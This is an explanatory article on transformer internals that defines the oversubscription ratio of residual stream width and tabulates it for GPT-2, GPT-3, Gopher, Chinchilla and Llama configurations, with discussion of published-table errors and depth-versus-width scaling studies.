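# Oversubscription ratios of residual stream width across published transformer configurations

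## The residual stream and the ratio of writers to width

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind GPT-2, GPT-3 and nearly every large language model since. For each piece of text it processes, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from that list and adds the result back into it. The list has a fixed length, d_model, which is 768 in GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models. The total width of the outputs that all the layers add is about 60 times d_model in GPT-2 small and 480 times in GPT-3. This multiple is the oversubscription ratio, and anyone can calculate it from a few numbers in a model's published configuration.

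The ratio mainly interests researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer these networks. Whatever an early layer computes can reach a later layer only through the stream. If thousands of components add into a few hundred dimensions, their contributions have to overlap, and a researcher who inspects the stream sees the mixture. How much harm this overlap does in a working model is harder to determine than the ratio.

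### How a token passes through the network

GPT-2 is a decoder-only transformer, meaning it omits the encoder that the original transformer used for translation. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, each with an embedding, which is a learned vector of d_model numbers. Every token in a text has its own residual stream. According to *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), the model starts this stream by adding the token's embedding to a second learned vector of the same length, which marks the token's position in the text.

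Twelve layers follow in GPT-2 small, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer inside it.

The attention layer moves information between tokens. In this model it has twelve attention heads, which run in parallel. For each token, a head multiplies the token's stream by a matrix to get a vector of 64 numbers, the query. It multiplies the streams of that token and all earlier tokens by two more matrices to get a key and a value for each, also 64 numbers long. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of 64, is the score for that key's token. A softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The average of the values under these weights is the head's result vector, still 64 numbers long. One last matrix expands it to 768 numbers so that the model can add it to the stream.

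The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which many papers call a feedforward network, works on one token at a time. In GPT-2 small it has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the stream and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function to produce a single number, its activation. A down-projection matrix turns the 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, which the model also adds to the stream. After the twelfth layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

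Researchers say that a layer "reads" the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds its output. A layer can change the stream only by addition, so it can erase an entry only by adding the entry's negative.

Before each attention layer and each MLP layer, GPT-2 normalises a copy of the stream by subtracting the mean of the 768 numbers, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. McCormick warns in *Patterns and Messages*, a tutorial series on transformers, that the purely additive picture is therefore not quite correct, since computing the exact output requires putting the normalisations back in the right places. The discrepancy is small because everything except the division by the standard deviation is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which can be merged into the neighbouring matrices, and the division only rescales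 a layer's whole input. Normalisation does not change the count of writers, because it adds no new term to the stream.

### Each head and each neuron adds its own term

The usual description of an attention layer hides how separate the heads are. In most textbooks and most code, the layer stacks the result vectors of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies that by a single output matrix, which looks like a step where the heads get blended. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a long study from the AI company Anthropic, show that the blending is only apparent. Write r_1 to r_12 for the twelve result vectors. In GPT-2 small the stacked vector has 12 × 64 = 768 entries, and the output matrix W_O has 768 rows and 768 columns. Cut W_O into twelve vertical strips of 64 columns each. By the ordinary rules of matrix multiplication,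 the first strip only ever meets the entries from the first head, the second strip those from the second head, and so on:

W_O × (r_1, r_2, …, r_12 stacked) = W_O,1 r_1 + W_O,2 r_2 + … + W_O,12 r_12

Each head therefore has its own output matrix and adds its own term to the stream, independently of the other eleven. Programmers prefer the stacked version because one big multiplication runs faster than twelve small ones. The additive form is easiest to see in an attention-only transformer, a simplified research model without MLP layers. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) explains that the stream at any layer of such a model consists only of the embeddings plus the outputs of all the heads in earlier layers.

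MLP layers come apart in the same way, and more finely. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, rewrite the output of the layer as a sum over its neurons:

MLP output = n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + … + n_3072 w_3072

Here n_u is the activation of neuron u, a single number that depends on the input, and w_u is a vector of 768 numbers that stays fixed after training. This vector is one column of the down-projection, or one row in the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, who use row vectors. The neuron can only add multiples of w_u to the stream.

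Heads and neurons now look like different sorts of writer, one adding a 64-number result through a matrix and the other a multiple of one vector. They fit into a single count all the same, because a matrix times a vector is always a sum of the matrix's columns, each multiplied by one entry of the vector. A head with a result vector of 64 numbers adds 64 columns in varying amounts. A neuron adds one. Lay all of these columns from all the layers side by side, and everything the network ever adds to a token's stream becomes one very wide matrix W times one very long vector of amounts, a:

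final stream = embeddings + W a

W has d_model rows, and its number of columns is the total width of the writers. The oversubscription ratio is the number of columns divided by the number of rows.

A head's 64 columns matter only through the subspace they span, since one could rotate the head's result vector in its 64-dimensional space, undo the rotation in the output matrix, and get a model that behaves identically. The same rotation is not possible for neurons, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, because of the nonlinear function inside the MLP layer, so each neuron's column is specific to it. In both cases the columns can still be counted, giving 64 per head and one per neuron. The count for a head is 64 even though it adds a vector of 768 numbers, because those vectors always lie in a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream.

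A matrix with 768 rows has at most 768 linearly independent columns. If W has more columns than that, different sets of amounts can produce exactly the same stream, and no linear read could recover every amount if the amounts could take any values. In practice the amounts are constrained, because activations in later layers depend on those in earlier ones, and many attention scores and activations are so close to zero that, as McCormick notes, one could ignore the vectors they multiply. The shape of W therefore limits what a linear read could recover in the worst case, but does not determine how much a trained model loses on ordinary text.

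### The bandwidth passage of 2021

The comparison between writers and width comes from a short passage in the study by Elhage and colleagues. They describe the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and every layer communicates through it, and they liken its dimensions to memory or bandwidth.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" first gives reasons to think the residual stream has plenty of room. A large model's stream has thousands of dimensions, sometimes tens of thousands, and each attention head touches only 64 or 128 of them at a time, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces. What a layer writes stays in the stream until another layer removes it. The paper also reports a principal component analysis of token embeddings and unembeddings, which found them concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions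 in models with a large d_model. That leaves most of the stream available to the layers.

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer as an example. The 25 layers up to that point have 25 × 4 = 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the 25 layers after it. The first group can pass information to the second only through the one vector between them, "somehow communicating in superposition", which means storing more separate signals than there are dimensions, in overlapping directions.

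The figure of 100 covers neurons only, even though Elhage and colleagues name attention heads' result dimensions among the sources of demand a few lines earlier. In models of GPT-2's design the result vectors of one layer's heads add up to one full d_model. Each layer then contributes five widths where the example has four, and the 25 layers before the midpoint contribute 125. (On the far side the heads act as readers, with three reading matrices each, so the same correction does not carry over.)

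Elhage and colleagues call a vector in this position a "bottleneck activation", meaning a lower-dimensional intermediate between two higher-dimensional activations, where an activation is any vector the network computes. Between two neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 small, the path narrows fourfold, from 3,072 numbers to 768, then widens back to 3,072. But the same 768 numbers are also the only route from the first MLP layer to the twelfth and from the third to the eighth, so Elhage and colleagues consider the real bottleneck much more extreme than fourfold. The value vector inside an attention head is also a bottleneck, with 64 numbers between two streams of 768. It is the only way for that head to carry anything from one token to another.

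"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" does not study the residual stream directly, partly because bottleneck activations were expected to be unusually hard to interpret. Instead, it multiplies the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of a later one and studies the product, which it calls virtual weights. For two MLP layers of GPT-2 small, the product is a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix, with one entry for each pair of neurons across the two layers. The bottleneck still limits the rank of this matrix to at most 768, the width of the stream.

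The factor of 100 is arithmetic and holds for any model with the stated shape. The claim that bandwidth is in high demand is an expectation based on that arithmetic, and the paper presents it as one. The additional evidence is modest. Some neurons and heads have weights that look suited to cancelling what other layers wrote, which the paper describes as hints.

### A term from network engineering

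Elhage and colleagues compare demand with bandwidth but do not name the multiple. Network engineers have long called the same kind of comparison oversubscription. Al-Fares, Loukissas and Vahdat (2008), in *A Scalable, Commodity Data Center Network Architecture*, define it as the ratio of the worst-case combined bandwidth of the machines at the edge of a network to its bisection bandwidth, roughly the capacity between one half of the network and the other. At 1:1, every machine can talk to any other at the full speed of its own connection, regardless of other traffic. At 5:1, some patterns of traffic leave each machine with only 20% of that speed. The paper reports that typical data centres of the time ran at between 2.5:1 and 8:1.

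Each edge switch in their study has 48 ports of 1 gigabit per second for the machines below and four links of 10 gigabits per second to the levels above. If every machine sent data beyond the switch at full speed, the switch would receive 48 gigabits per second but could pass on only 40, an oversubscription ratio of 1.2:1. Engineers accept such ratios, and much higher ones, because full capacity is expensive and the machines seldom all send at full speed at once.

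The last point also applies to transformers. An oversubscription ratio compares possible demand with capacity, so one can calculate it from the wiring diagram without observing traffic, and a data centre with a ratio of 8:1 may run for years without problems.

Other parts of the analogy are weaker. An overloaded switch delays or drops packets, while every write to the residual stream is added to it. Any interference appears later, when a layer reads from the stream and picks up the component of every write along the direction it reads. The units also differ, since each dimension of the stream holds a number at finite precision, while a network link's capacity is measured in bits per second. A ratio of 60 in GPT-2 small therefore does not mean that the model is seven or eight times as overloaded as a data centre at 8:1.

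### The definition, and GPT-2 small in full

For one layer of a transformer the definition is

per-layer ratio = (n_heads × d_head + d_ff) / d_model

where n_heads is the number of attention heads in the layer, d_head the size of each head's result vector, and d_ff the number of neurons in the MLP layer. The product n_heads × d_head is the head output width. It is the length of the stacked vector from before, ahead of the multiplication by W_O. The quotient d_ff / d_model has a name too, the MLP expansion ratio. The whole-model ratio is the sum of the per-layer ratios over all the layers, and for a model whose L layers all have the same shape it is L times the per-layer ratio. "Oversubscription ratio" without further qualification means the whole-model figure.

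The numbers for GPT-2 small are easy to find, if slightly scattered. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the reference page of the main platform for sharing AI models, lists a width of 768, 12 layers and 12 heads as the defaults. It has no explicit figure for the MLP layer. MosaicML, a company that made software for training models, gives 3,072 neurons for its GPT-2 model of the same depth, width and number of heads. The head size is 768 / 12 = 64. Then:

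- the heads of one layer have a total output width of 12 × 64 = 768;
- the MLP layer adds 3,072 neurons, which makes 3,840 for the layer;
- 3,840 / 768 = 5, the per-layer ratio;
- twelve layers come to 12 × 3,840 = 46,080, and 46,080 / 768 = 60.

Of the 60, neurons account for 48 and heads for 12.

Each layer adds 5 widths of output to the stream, so the total is 5 after the first layer, 30 after the sixth, and 60 only after the twelfth. The last MLP layer reads a stream that has received the output of eleven full layers and the heads of the twelfth, or 11 × 5 + 1 = 56 widths. Only the unembedding reads the stream with all 60. The figure in the 2021 passage is 100 or 125 because it is for the midpoint of a 50-layer model, whose full ratio would be 250.

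The ratio excludes the embeddings because it treats them as the stream's starting point and counts only what the layers add. Counting the token embedding as one more writer of full width would raise GPT-2 small's ratio from 60 to 61, and counting the position embedding too would raise it to 62. But one could also argue that each of the 50,257 vocabulary entries is a separate direction that something may write, just as each neuron is. These entries outnumber the 46,080 directions from all the heads and neurons together, so counting them would more than double the ratio. It would also make the ratio depend heavily on vocabulary size, which has little to do with how layers communicate.

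The ratio also excludes biases. A bias is a constant vector that a layer adds to the stream with its output. It is the same for every token and every text, so it uses none of the stream's capacity for information that varies with the input. Elhage and colleagues omit biases for simplicity and note that a model without them can imitate one that has them. Ferrando and colleagues also omit them, following recent models, such as Llama and PaLM, that have no biases.

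The count is per token, so it does not depend on the length of the text. McCormick instead draws a separate "message" from every token for each head, and a count of those messages grows with the text. The ratio includes each head once, because only the head's average over the earlier tokens reaches the stream. It includes every neuron, whether or not the neuron is active on a given token. The ratio covers only writing to the stream. The directions that a layer reads from the stream have a separate total and their own read-side ratio.

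### Why width cancels: the 5L rule

GPT-2 small comes out at exactly 5 per layer because of two habits of design. Its heads are full-width, meaning that n_heads × d_head equals d_model, and its MLP layers have an expansion ratio of four, meaning that d_ff equals 4 × d_model. Put both into the definition:

per-layer ratio = (d_model + 4 × d_model) / d_model = 5

Since d_model drops out, any transformer with these two habits has an oversubscription ratio of 5L, five times its number of layers, however wide or narrow it is. GPT-3 has 96 layers, which gives the 480. The three GPT-2 configurations that MosaicML lists, which differ in width and depth together, follow the rule:

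| Configuration | Layers | d_model | Head output width | d_ff | Per-layer ratio | Whole-model ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 52M | 8 | 512 | 512 | 2,048 | 5 | 40 |
| GPT-2 83M | 10 | 640 | 640 | 2,560 | 5 | 50 |
| GPT-2 125M | 12 | 768 | 768 | 3,072 | 5 | 60 |

(For the smallest of the three, MosaicML prints an attention width of 8, the same as its number of heads. That looks like a slip for 512, the value that fits the pattern of the other two.)

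An attention-only transformer with full-width heads has a ratio of L, because only the heads write. Elhage and colleagues built most of their argument on such models with one or two layers, which have ratios of 1 and 2, and typically twelve heads of 64 dimensions each. At a ratio of 1, ignoring the embeddings, each head could in principle have its own part of the stream. The models they studied therefore have almost none of the crowding that concerns them in the bandwidth passage. The full formula is needed for designs that depart from either convention.

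### Heads, features and parameters

The ratio is easily confused with other numbers that people quote about a model's size.

The oversubscription ratio does not depend on the number of heads, as long as the heads divide the same total width. GPT-2 small has 12 heads of 64 numbers in each layer, or 144 heads in all. If each layer had 24 heads of 32 numbers instead, the head output width would still be 768 and the ratio still 60. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-like models with either 8 or 16 heads per layer to see how reliably the same heads reappear across training runs. Changing from 8 heads to 16 would also leave the ratio unchanged if the total width stayed the same.

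It also does not count features, the human-interpretable properties of the input that a model represents, such as "this text is in French". A configuration file does not list the number of features. Researchers estimate features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which expresses the model's internal vectors as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary whose size they choose. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small*, a page on a website for browsing such dictionaries, lists at least six releases for this model, from OpenAI, Apollo Research and others. The model's 46,080 writing directions are the same under all of them. Many neurons might write along nearly the same direction and contribute to a single feature, or one neuron might contribute to dozens.

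The ratio is most likely to be confused with the parameter count, since both tend to grow with model size. In a layer with full-width heads and fourfold MLPs, the query, key, value and output matrices have d_model² parameters each, and the two MLP matrices have 4 × d_model² each, for a total of 12 × d_model² per layer. For GPT-2 small, that is 12 × 12 × 768² = 84,934,656 across all layers. The token and position embeddings add 39.4 million, and the sum matches the 124 million reported by Bali and colleagues. The MLP layers hold two thirds of the parameters inside the layers but account for four fifths of the ratio, because three of an attention head's four matrices are used for reading, compared with only half of a neuron's weights.

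Parameters grow with the square of the width, but the ratio does not depend on width. Doubling GPT-2 small's d_model to 1,536, with everything else kept in proportion, would quadruple the parameters in its layers to about 340 million and leave the ratio at 60. Doubling the number of layers to 24 instead would only double those parameters, to 170 million, but would raise the ratio to 120.

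## Depth: GPT-2, GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla

The next GPT-2 model up from the small one has 24 layers and a ratio of 120. The largest of the four, GPT-2 XL, has 48 layers and a ratio of 240. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented eight models with nearly the same design as GPT-2, the largest being GPT-3, with 96 layers. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), from DeepMind, described six models, the largest being Gopher. A few months later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) added Chinchilla, a smaller model than Gopher that was trained on more text with about the same amount of compute.

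All 19 models have an MLP expansion ratio of four, so by the 5L rule each oversubscription ratio is five times the number of layers. The designs differ in smaller ways that don't change the width of what a layer writes. GPT-3 alternates layers with full attention and layers whose heads attend only to nearby tokens. Gopher and Chinchilla encode positions differently from GPT-2 and use a simpler normalisation.

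| Model | Layers | d_model | Heads | Head size | d_ff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124M) | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 3,072 | 60 |
| GPT-2 medium (355M) | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 4,096 | 120 |
| GPT-2 large (774M) | 36 | 1,280 | 20 | 64 | 5,120 | 180 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 48 | 1,600 | 25 | 64 | 6,400 | 240 |
| GPT-3 Small (125M) | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 3,072 | 60 |
| GPT-3 Medium (350M) | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 4,096 | 120 |
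| GPT-3 Large (760M) | 24 | 1,536 | 16 | 96 | 6,144 | 120 |
| GPT-3 XL (1.3B) | 24 | 2,048 | 24† | 128 | 8,192 | 120 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 | 10,240 | 160 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 16,384 | 160 |
| GPT-3 13B | 40 | 5,140† | 40 | 128 | 20,560† | 200 |
| GPT-3 175B | 96 | 12,288 | 96 | 128 | 49,152 | 480 |
| Gopher family, 44M | 8 | 512 | 16 | 32 | 2,048 | 40 |
| Gopher family, 117M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 3,072 | 60 |
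| Gopher family, 417M | 12 | 1,536 | 12 | 128 | 6,144 | 60 |
| Gopher family, 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 8,192 | 120 |
| Gopher family, 7.1B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 16,384 | 160 |
| Gopher (280B) | 80 | 16,384 | 128 | 128 | 65,536 | 400 |
| Chinchilla (70B) | 80 | 8,192 | 64 | 128 | 32,768 | 400 |

(† As printed, or four times the printed width. These entries are probably errors, and the ratios in their rows follow the 5L rule.)

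### Size and ratio come apart

From GPT-3 Small to GPT-3 175B, the parameter count grows 1,400-fold, the width 16-fold, and the depth and the ratio 8-fold. Parameters inside the layers scale with depth times the square of width, so they grow 8 × 16² = 2,048-fold. The total grows less because embeddings make up almost a third of the small model and a negligible part of the large one. Most of the growth in parameters came from width, which does not affect the ratio.

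Between those two ends, the ratio changes in steps. GPT-3 Medium, Large and XL all have 24 layers and a ratio of 120, although XL has nearly four times as many parameters as Medium. In the Gopher family, the 117M and 417M models both have 12 layers of 12 heads and a ratio of 60, although the larger model is twice as wide.

Gopher and Chinchilla are the best-known pair of this kind. Hoffmann and colleagues kept Gopher's 80 layers and halved its width, which left a quarter of the parameters, and trained the resulting model on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Gopher. Chinchilla scored higher on most tests, including MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, where it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. Gopher has about 6.6 million writing directions in 16,384 dimensions, and Chinchilla has half as many of each, so the ratio is 400 for both.

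GPT-2 XL and GPT-3 XL are close in size, at 1.5 and 1.3 billion parameters, but GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of width 1,600, while GPT-3 XL has 24 layers of width 2,048. GPT-2 XL therefore has a ratio of 240, twice GPT-3 XL's 120. Its ratio is also higher than that of GPT-3 13B, a model almost nine times its size.

### Errors in published tables

Brown and colleagues list GPT-3 XL with 24 heads of size 128 at a width of 2,048. Taken literally, these figures give a head output width of 3,072, which is 1.5 times the stream width. The per-layer ratio would then be (3,072 + 8,192) / 2,048 = 5.5, and the whole-model ratio would be 132 instead of 120.

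Such a design would work, but the parameter count suggests that the entry is a misprint. With 3,072 numbers of head output, the four attention matrices of a layer would hold 4 × 2,048 × 3,072 = 25.2 million parameters and the two MLP matrices 33.6 million. That makes 1.41 billion over 24 layers, or 1.52 billion with the embeddings. If the heads' combined output matched the stream's width of 2,048, the total would be 1.32 billion, which fits the listed size of 1.3 billion. The intended entry is therefore most likely 16 heads of 128, as in the Gopher family's 1.4B model, which has the same depth and width, and 120 is the better figure for the ratio.

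The same check fails for GPT-3 13B. Its listed width is 5,140, but its 40 heads of 128 add up to 5,120. Both widths give about 12.9 billion parameters, so the listed 13.0 billion is consistent with either. However, 5,140 does not divide evenly among 40 heads, so it is probably a typo for 5,120. The discrepancy hardly affects the ratio, which is 199.8 with the values as listed.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find the best balance between model size and training data, and an appendix to their paper lists the 50 configurations they used. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recomputed the 50 model sizes with the standard formula, which counts four attention matrices per layer. Every result was smaller than the listed size, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. When they counted five attention matrices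 instead, 44 of the 50 results matched the listed sizes.

The fifth matrix probably comes from Gopher's method of encoding positions, which the Chinchilla models also use. Rae and colleagues took the method from the earlier Transformer-XL, which has an additional key matrix in each attention layer for the distance between two tokens. Counting that matrix gives 279.7 billion parameters for Gopher and 70.1 billion for Chinchilla, in line with their official sizes, while the standard formula gives only 258 and 65 billion. The extra matrix affects attention scores but writes nothing to the stream, so it doesn't change the ratio.

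The other six mismatches arise because the table reproduced by Schaeffer and colleagues differs from Hoffmann and colleagues' original in exactly those six rows. The model with 1,266 million parameters, which accounts for the 15.2% gap, has 22 layers in the original and 20 in the copy. With the original values, using five matrices reproduces all 50 sizes almost exactly, and the largest gap under the standard formula drops to about 7.7%.

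Schaeffer and colleagues found that Chinchilla's main result, roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, holds whichever set of sizes one uses. The oversubscription ratio is more sensitive to a miscopied layer count because it is proportional to depth. For example, the model with 1,266 million parameters has a ratio of 110 with 22 layers and 100 with 20.

An odd entry can also be correct. In six of the 50 configurations (not the same six), the combined width of the heads differs from d_model. The model listed at 14,940 million parameters has 32 heads of width 128, which total 4,096, but its d_model is 4,992. The five-matrix formula gives 14,939 million parameters for those values, and would give about 16,035 million if the heads were full-width. The narrower heads were evidently deliberate, so the ratio should use their actual width, which gives 49 × (4,096 + 19,968) / 4,992 = 236 instead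 of the 245 given by the 5L rule.

### The ratio at a cut

To describe the situation partway through a model, one can cut the stream after layer l and compare what the layers before the cut have written with what the layers after it have yet to write. In a model with L conventional layers, measured in multiples of d_model:

written before the cut = 5 × l

still to be written = 5 × (L − l)

GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a cut at the midpoint falls after layer 48 and gives an oversubscription ratio of 240 on each side. The same calculation gives 200 for Gopher and Chinchilla, 120 for GPT-2 XL, and 30 for GPT-2 small. If we count only neurons, as Elhage and colleagues did to get 100 for their 50-layer example, GPT-3's ratio is 192 on each side. It has 2,359,296 neurons before the cut and the same number after it, connected by 12,288 numbers for each token.

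The two sides always add up to the whole-model ratio, but the position of the cut affects how many pairs of neurons it separates. In each pair, the earlier neuron can in principle influence the later one through the stream. The number of pairs is largest at the midpoint, where GPT-3 has about 5.6 trillion, more than thirty times the number of parameters in the whole model. After layer 12, where the neurons divide 48 to 336, it has fewer than half as many. Training cannot set all 5.6 trillion connections independently, since their matrix of virtual weights has a rank of at most 12,288.

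A cut can also fall inside a layer. Just after attention in GPT-3's layer 49, the heads have added one more width, so there are 241 widths before the cut and 239 after it.

Attention does not get around the cut. A head in layer 60 can also fetch information from the streams of earlier tokens, but each of those streams has passed through the same cut, with its own 12,288 numbers and 240 widths of writing before it. A longer text gives later layers more streams to read from, but it also multiplies the writers by the same factor.

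The count weights early and late layers equally, although the influence of late layers may fade in practice. It also includes everything written before the cut, even anything a later layer has since cancelled. A figure of 240 is therefore an upper bound on how much the first 48 layers write for later layers to use.

### Why these depths?

GPT-3 has a ratio of 480 because the ratio is five times the depth and the model has 96 layers. Hardware explains much of the choice of depth. Brown and colleagues split each model across many GPUs, both by layer and within layers, and chose the exact dimensions to spread the work evenly and keep data transfer between GPUs low.

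They felt free to do this because *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, had found that, at a fixed number of parameters, a model's shape made little difference to its loss over a wide range. Loss is the average penalty for the probabilities a model assigns to the actual next token, and lower is better. A transformer with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2 XL's shape. With conventional layers, the 6-layer model has an oversubscription ratio of 30, and the one with GPT-2 XL's shape has a ratio of 240.

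*The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, also from 2020, set a more definite limit on depth. Levine and colleagues argued from theory that adding layers uses parameters efficiently only up to a threshold, which rises with the logarithm of the width. They then used experiments with smaller networks to recommend a depth for each model size. By that standard GPT-3 was too deep, and a model with a trillion parameters should be about 30,000 wide. Such a model would have about 93 conventional layers, for a ratio of around 460. If designers had followed this advice, the ratio would have stopped growing at roughly GPT-3's level.

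Hoffmann and colleagues cite Levine's recommendations and say they made their models slightly shallower than recommended because these ran faster on their hardware. Layers have to run one after another, while several chips can split a wide matrix and process the parts at the same time. Designers who want speed therefore have a reason to prefer width, and so a lower ratio, that is unrelated to how well the model predicts text.

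### Depth and width in recent scaling studies

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have returned to the question with larger sweeps of models, and they disagree. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, defend the view that shape matters little near the optimum. In their account, the part of the loss that depends on the model's dimensions has two terms:

c_m / width + c_ℓ / depth

The constants c_m and c_ℓ must be measured. Liu and Gore attribute the width term to interference between features that share dimensions, and the depth term to layers that each make a similar small correction, so that more layers average out more error. Because parameters grow with width² × depth, minimising the sum at a fixed parameter count gives a constant best ratio of width to depth, c_m / (2 × c_ℓ).

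They fitted the constants to the losses of Hoffmann and colleagues' models and found a best value of about 64 dimensions of width per layer. The optimum is very flat. They estimate that any value from 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss, the part a better model could remove, by less than 5%. GPT-2 XL (33), Chinchilla (102) and GPT-3 (128) are inside that range, and Gopher, at 205, is slightly above it.

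By Liu and Gore's numbers, two models in this flat region can be equal in size and nearly equal in quality, yet differ more than fourfold in their oversubscription ratios. For a model with as many parameters in its layers as GPT-3, a width-to-depth value of 180 means about 76 layers and an oversubscription ratio of 380. A value of 64 means about 152 layers and a ratio of 760, and a value of 20 means about 331 layers and a ratio of 1,650. The fit assumes that loss falls exactly in proportion to 1/width and 1/depth, and the figure of 64 depends on that assumption.

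Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* that the best shape changes with model size. They trained small transformers in 152 configurations, at twelve sizes from 0.3 to 50 million parameters. The best depth rose from 6 layers in the smallest models to 20 at 10 million parameters and 40 at 50 million, the same depth as GPT-3 13B. In their fitted curve, the best depth grows as the 0.46 power of the parameter count and width only as the 0.27 power.

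These models are unusual because they process text byte by byte and their attention heads have only four dimensions. Extending the curve to 175 billion parameters would give about 1,350 layers, and Sun and colleagues decline to offer it as a rule for large models.

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, reach the opposite conclusion. After training 30 transformers of up to 7 billion parameters, they argue that width should grow much faster than depth, with width proportional to training compute to the power 0.34 and depth to the power 0.12. Beyond a critical depth, they say, extra layers make a model worse. Their main example compares a model with 32 layers of width 4,096 to one with 64 layers of width 2,816. The oversubscription ratios are 160 and 320. The deeper model's loss was higher by 0.12 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss. The deeper model was also about 7% smaller,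 but by Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula, that size difference should account for only about 0.005 nats.

Converted to the same terms, the three fits make very different predictions for the ratio as models grow:

| Source of the trend | Layers grow with parameters to the power | Ratio after a thousandfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fahim and Karim | 0.15 | 2.8 times as high |
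| GPT-3 family, Small to 175B | 0.27 | 6.6 times as high |
| Liu and Gore | 0.33 | 10 times as high |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.46 | 24 times as high |

Fahim and Karim's critical depth is the least convincing of these results. Their working formula, 2.43 times the natural logarithm of the width, gives a critical depth of about 23 layers for GPT-3. It gives only 18 to 20 layers for the widths of their own best models at 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, but those models have 24, 40 and 32 layers. The evidence at small scale is also weak. At width 512, loss rose from 3.435 with 16 layers to 3.468 with 24, then fell to 3.441 with 32, and they trained each depth only once.

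A further problem is the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights. Fahim and Karim report one peak learning rate for all their models, and a rate that suits 32 layers may not suit 64. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Don't be lazy* how much such settings can matter. They compared a model with 32 layers of width 1,984 to one with 179 layers of width 832. If the layers are conventional, both models have about 1.5 billion parameters in them, and the oversubscription ratios are 160 and 895.

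Under µP, a standard set of rules for adjusting initial weights and learning rates as a model gets wider, the very deep model's loss was 0.084 higher. Dey and colleagues' method, CompleteP, extends the rules to depth. Among other changes, it divides each layer's output by a factor proportional to the number of layers before adding it to the stream. It improved both models, but the deep one more. This cut the gap to 0.044, so roughly half of the deep model's apparent disadvantage had come from the training recipe.

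There is not yet a theoretical basis for choosing between these trends. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that engineers commonly scale width and depth in fixed proportion, and that existing theory could not justify this as the best use of compute. When width and depth scale this way, the oversubscription ratio grows with the cube root of the parameter count, so doubling the ratio requires eight times as many parameters.

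## MLP expansion: the Llama models and gated MLPs

Chinchilla has 80 layers of width 8,192 and an oversubscription ratio of 400. Meta's Llama 1 65B, released about a year later, has the same depth and width but a ratio of 295. In both models, the attention heads in each layer write d_model dimensions in total, so the whole difference comes from the MLP layers. Llama 1 65B has about a third fewer MLP neurons because Meta switched to a gated MLP, in which each neuron needs more weights.

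### How a gated neuron works

A gated neuron reads the residual stream along two directions and multiplies the results, whereas a neuron in GPT-2 or Chinchilla reads along only one. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested several versions of this design with different nonlinear functions. One version, SwiGLU, has become the most common in recent language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024).

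Let x be the normalised copy of the stream that the layer receives. A SwiGLU neuron u has a gate direction g_u, an up direction v_u and a writing direction w_u, each with d_model entries. It works as follows:

1. It takes the dot product of x with g_u.
2. It passes the result through the Swish function, z / (1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z.
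3. It takes the dot product of x with v_u and leaves that number as it is.
4. It multiplies the two numbers to get its activation, n_u = Swish(g_u · x) × (v_u · x).
5. It adds n_u w_u to the stream.

Suppose the gate reading is 2 and the up reading is −3. Swish(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about −5.3. If the gate reading were −4 instead, Swish would be about −0.07 and the activation about 0.2. The gate is then almost closed, so the up reading has little effect on the activation.

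The example also shows that a gated neuron can add a large amount of its direction with either sign. A GPT-2 neuron adds its direction almost only in positive amounts, because its nonlinear function, GELU, never returns less than about −0.17. A gated neuron still has only one writing direction, so it counts as one column in the matrix W of all writers.

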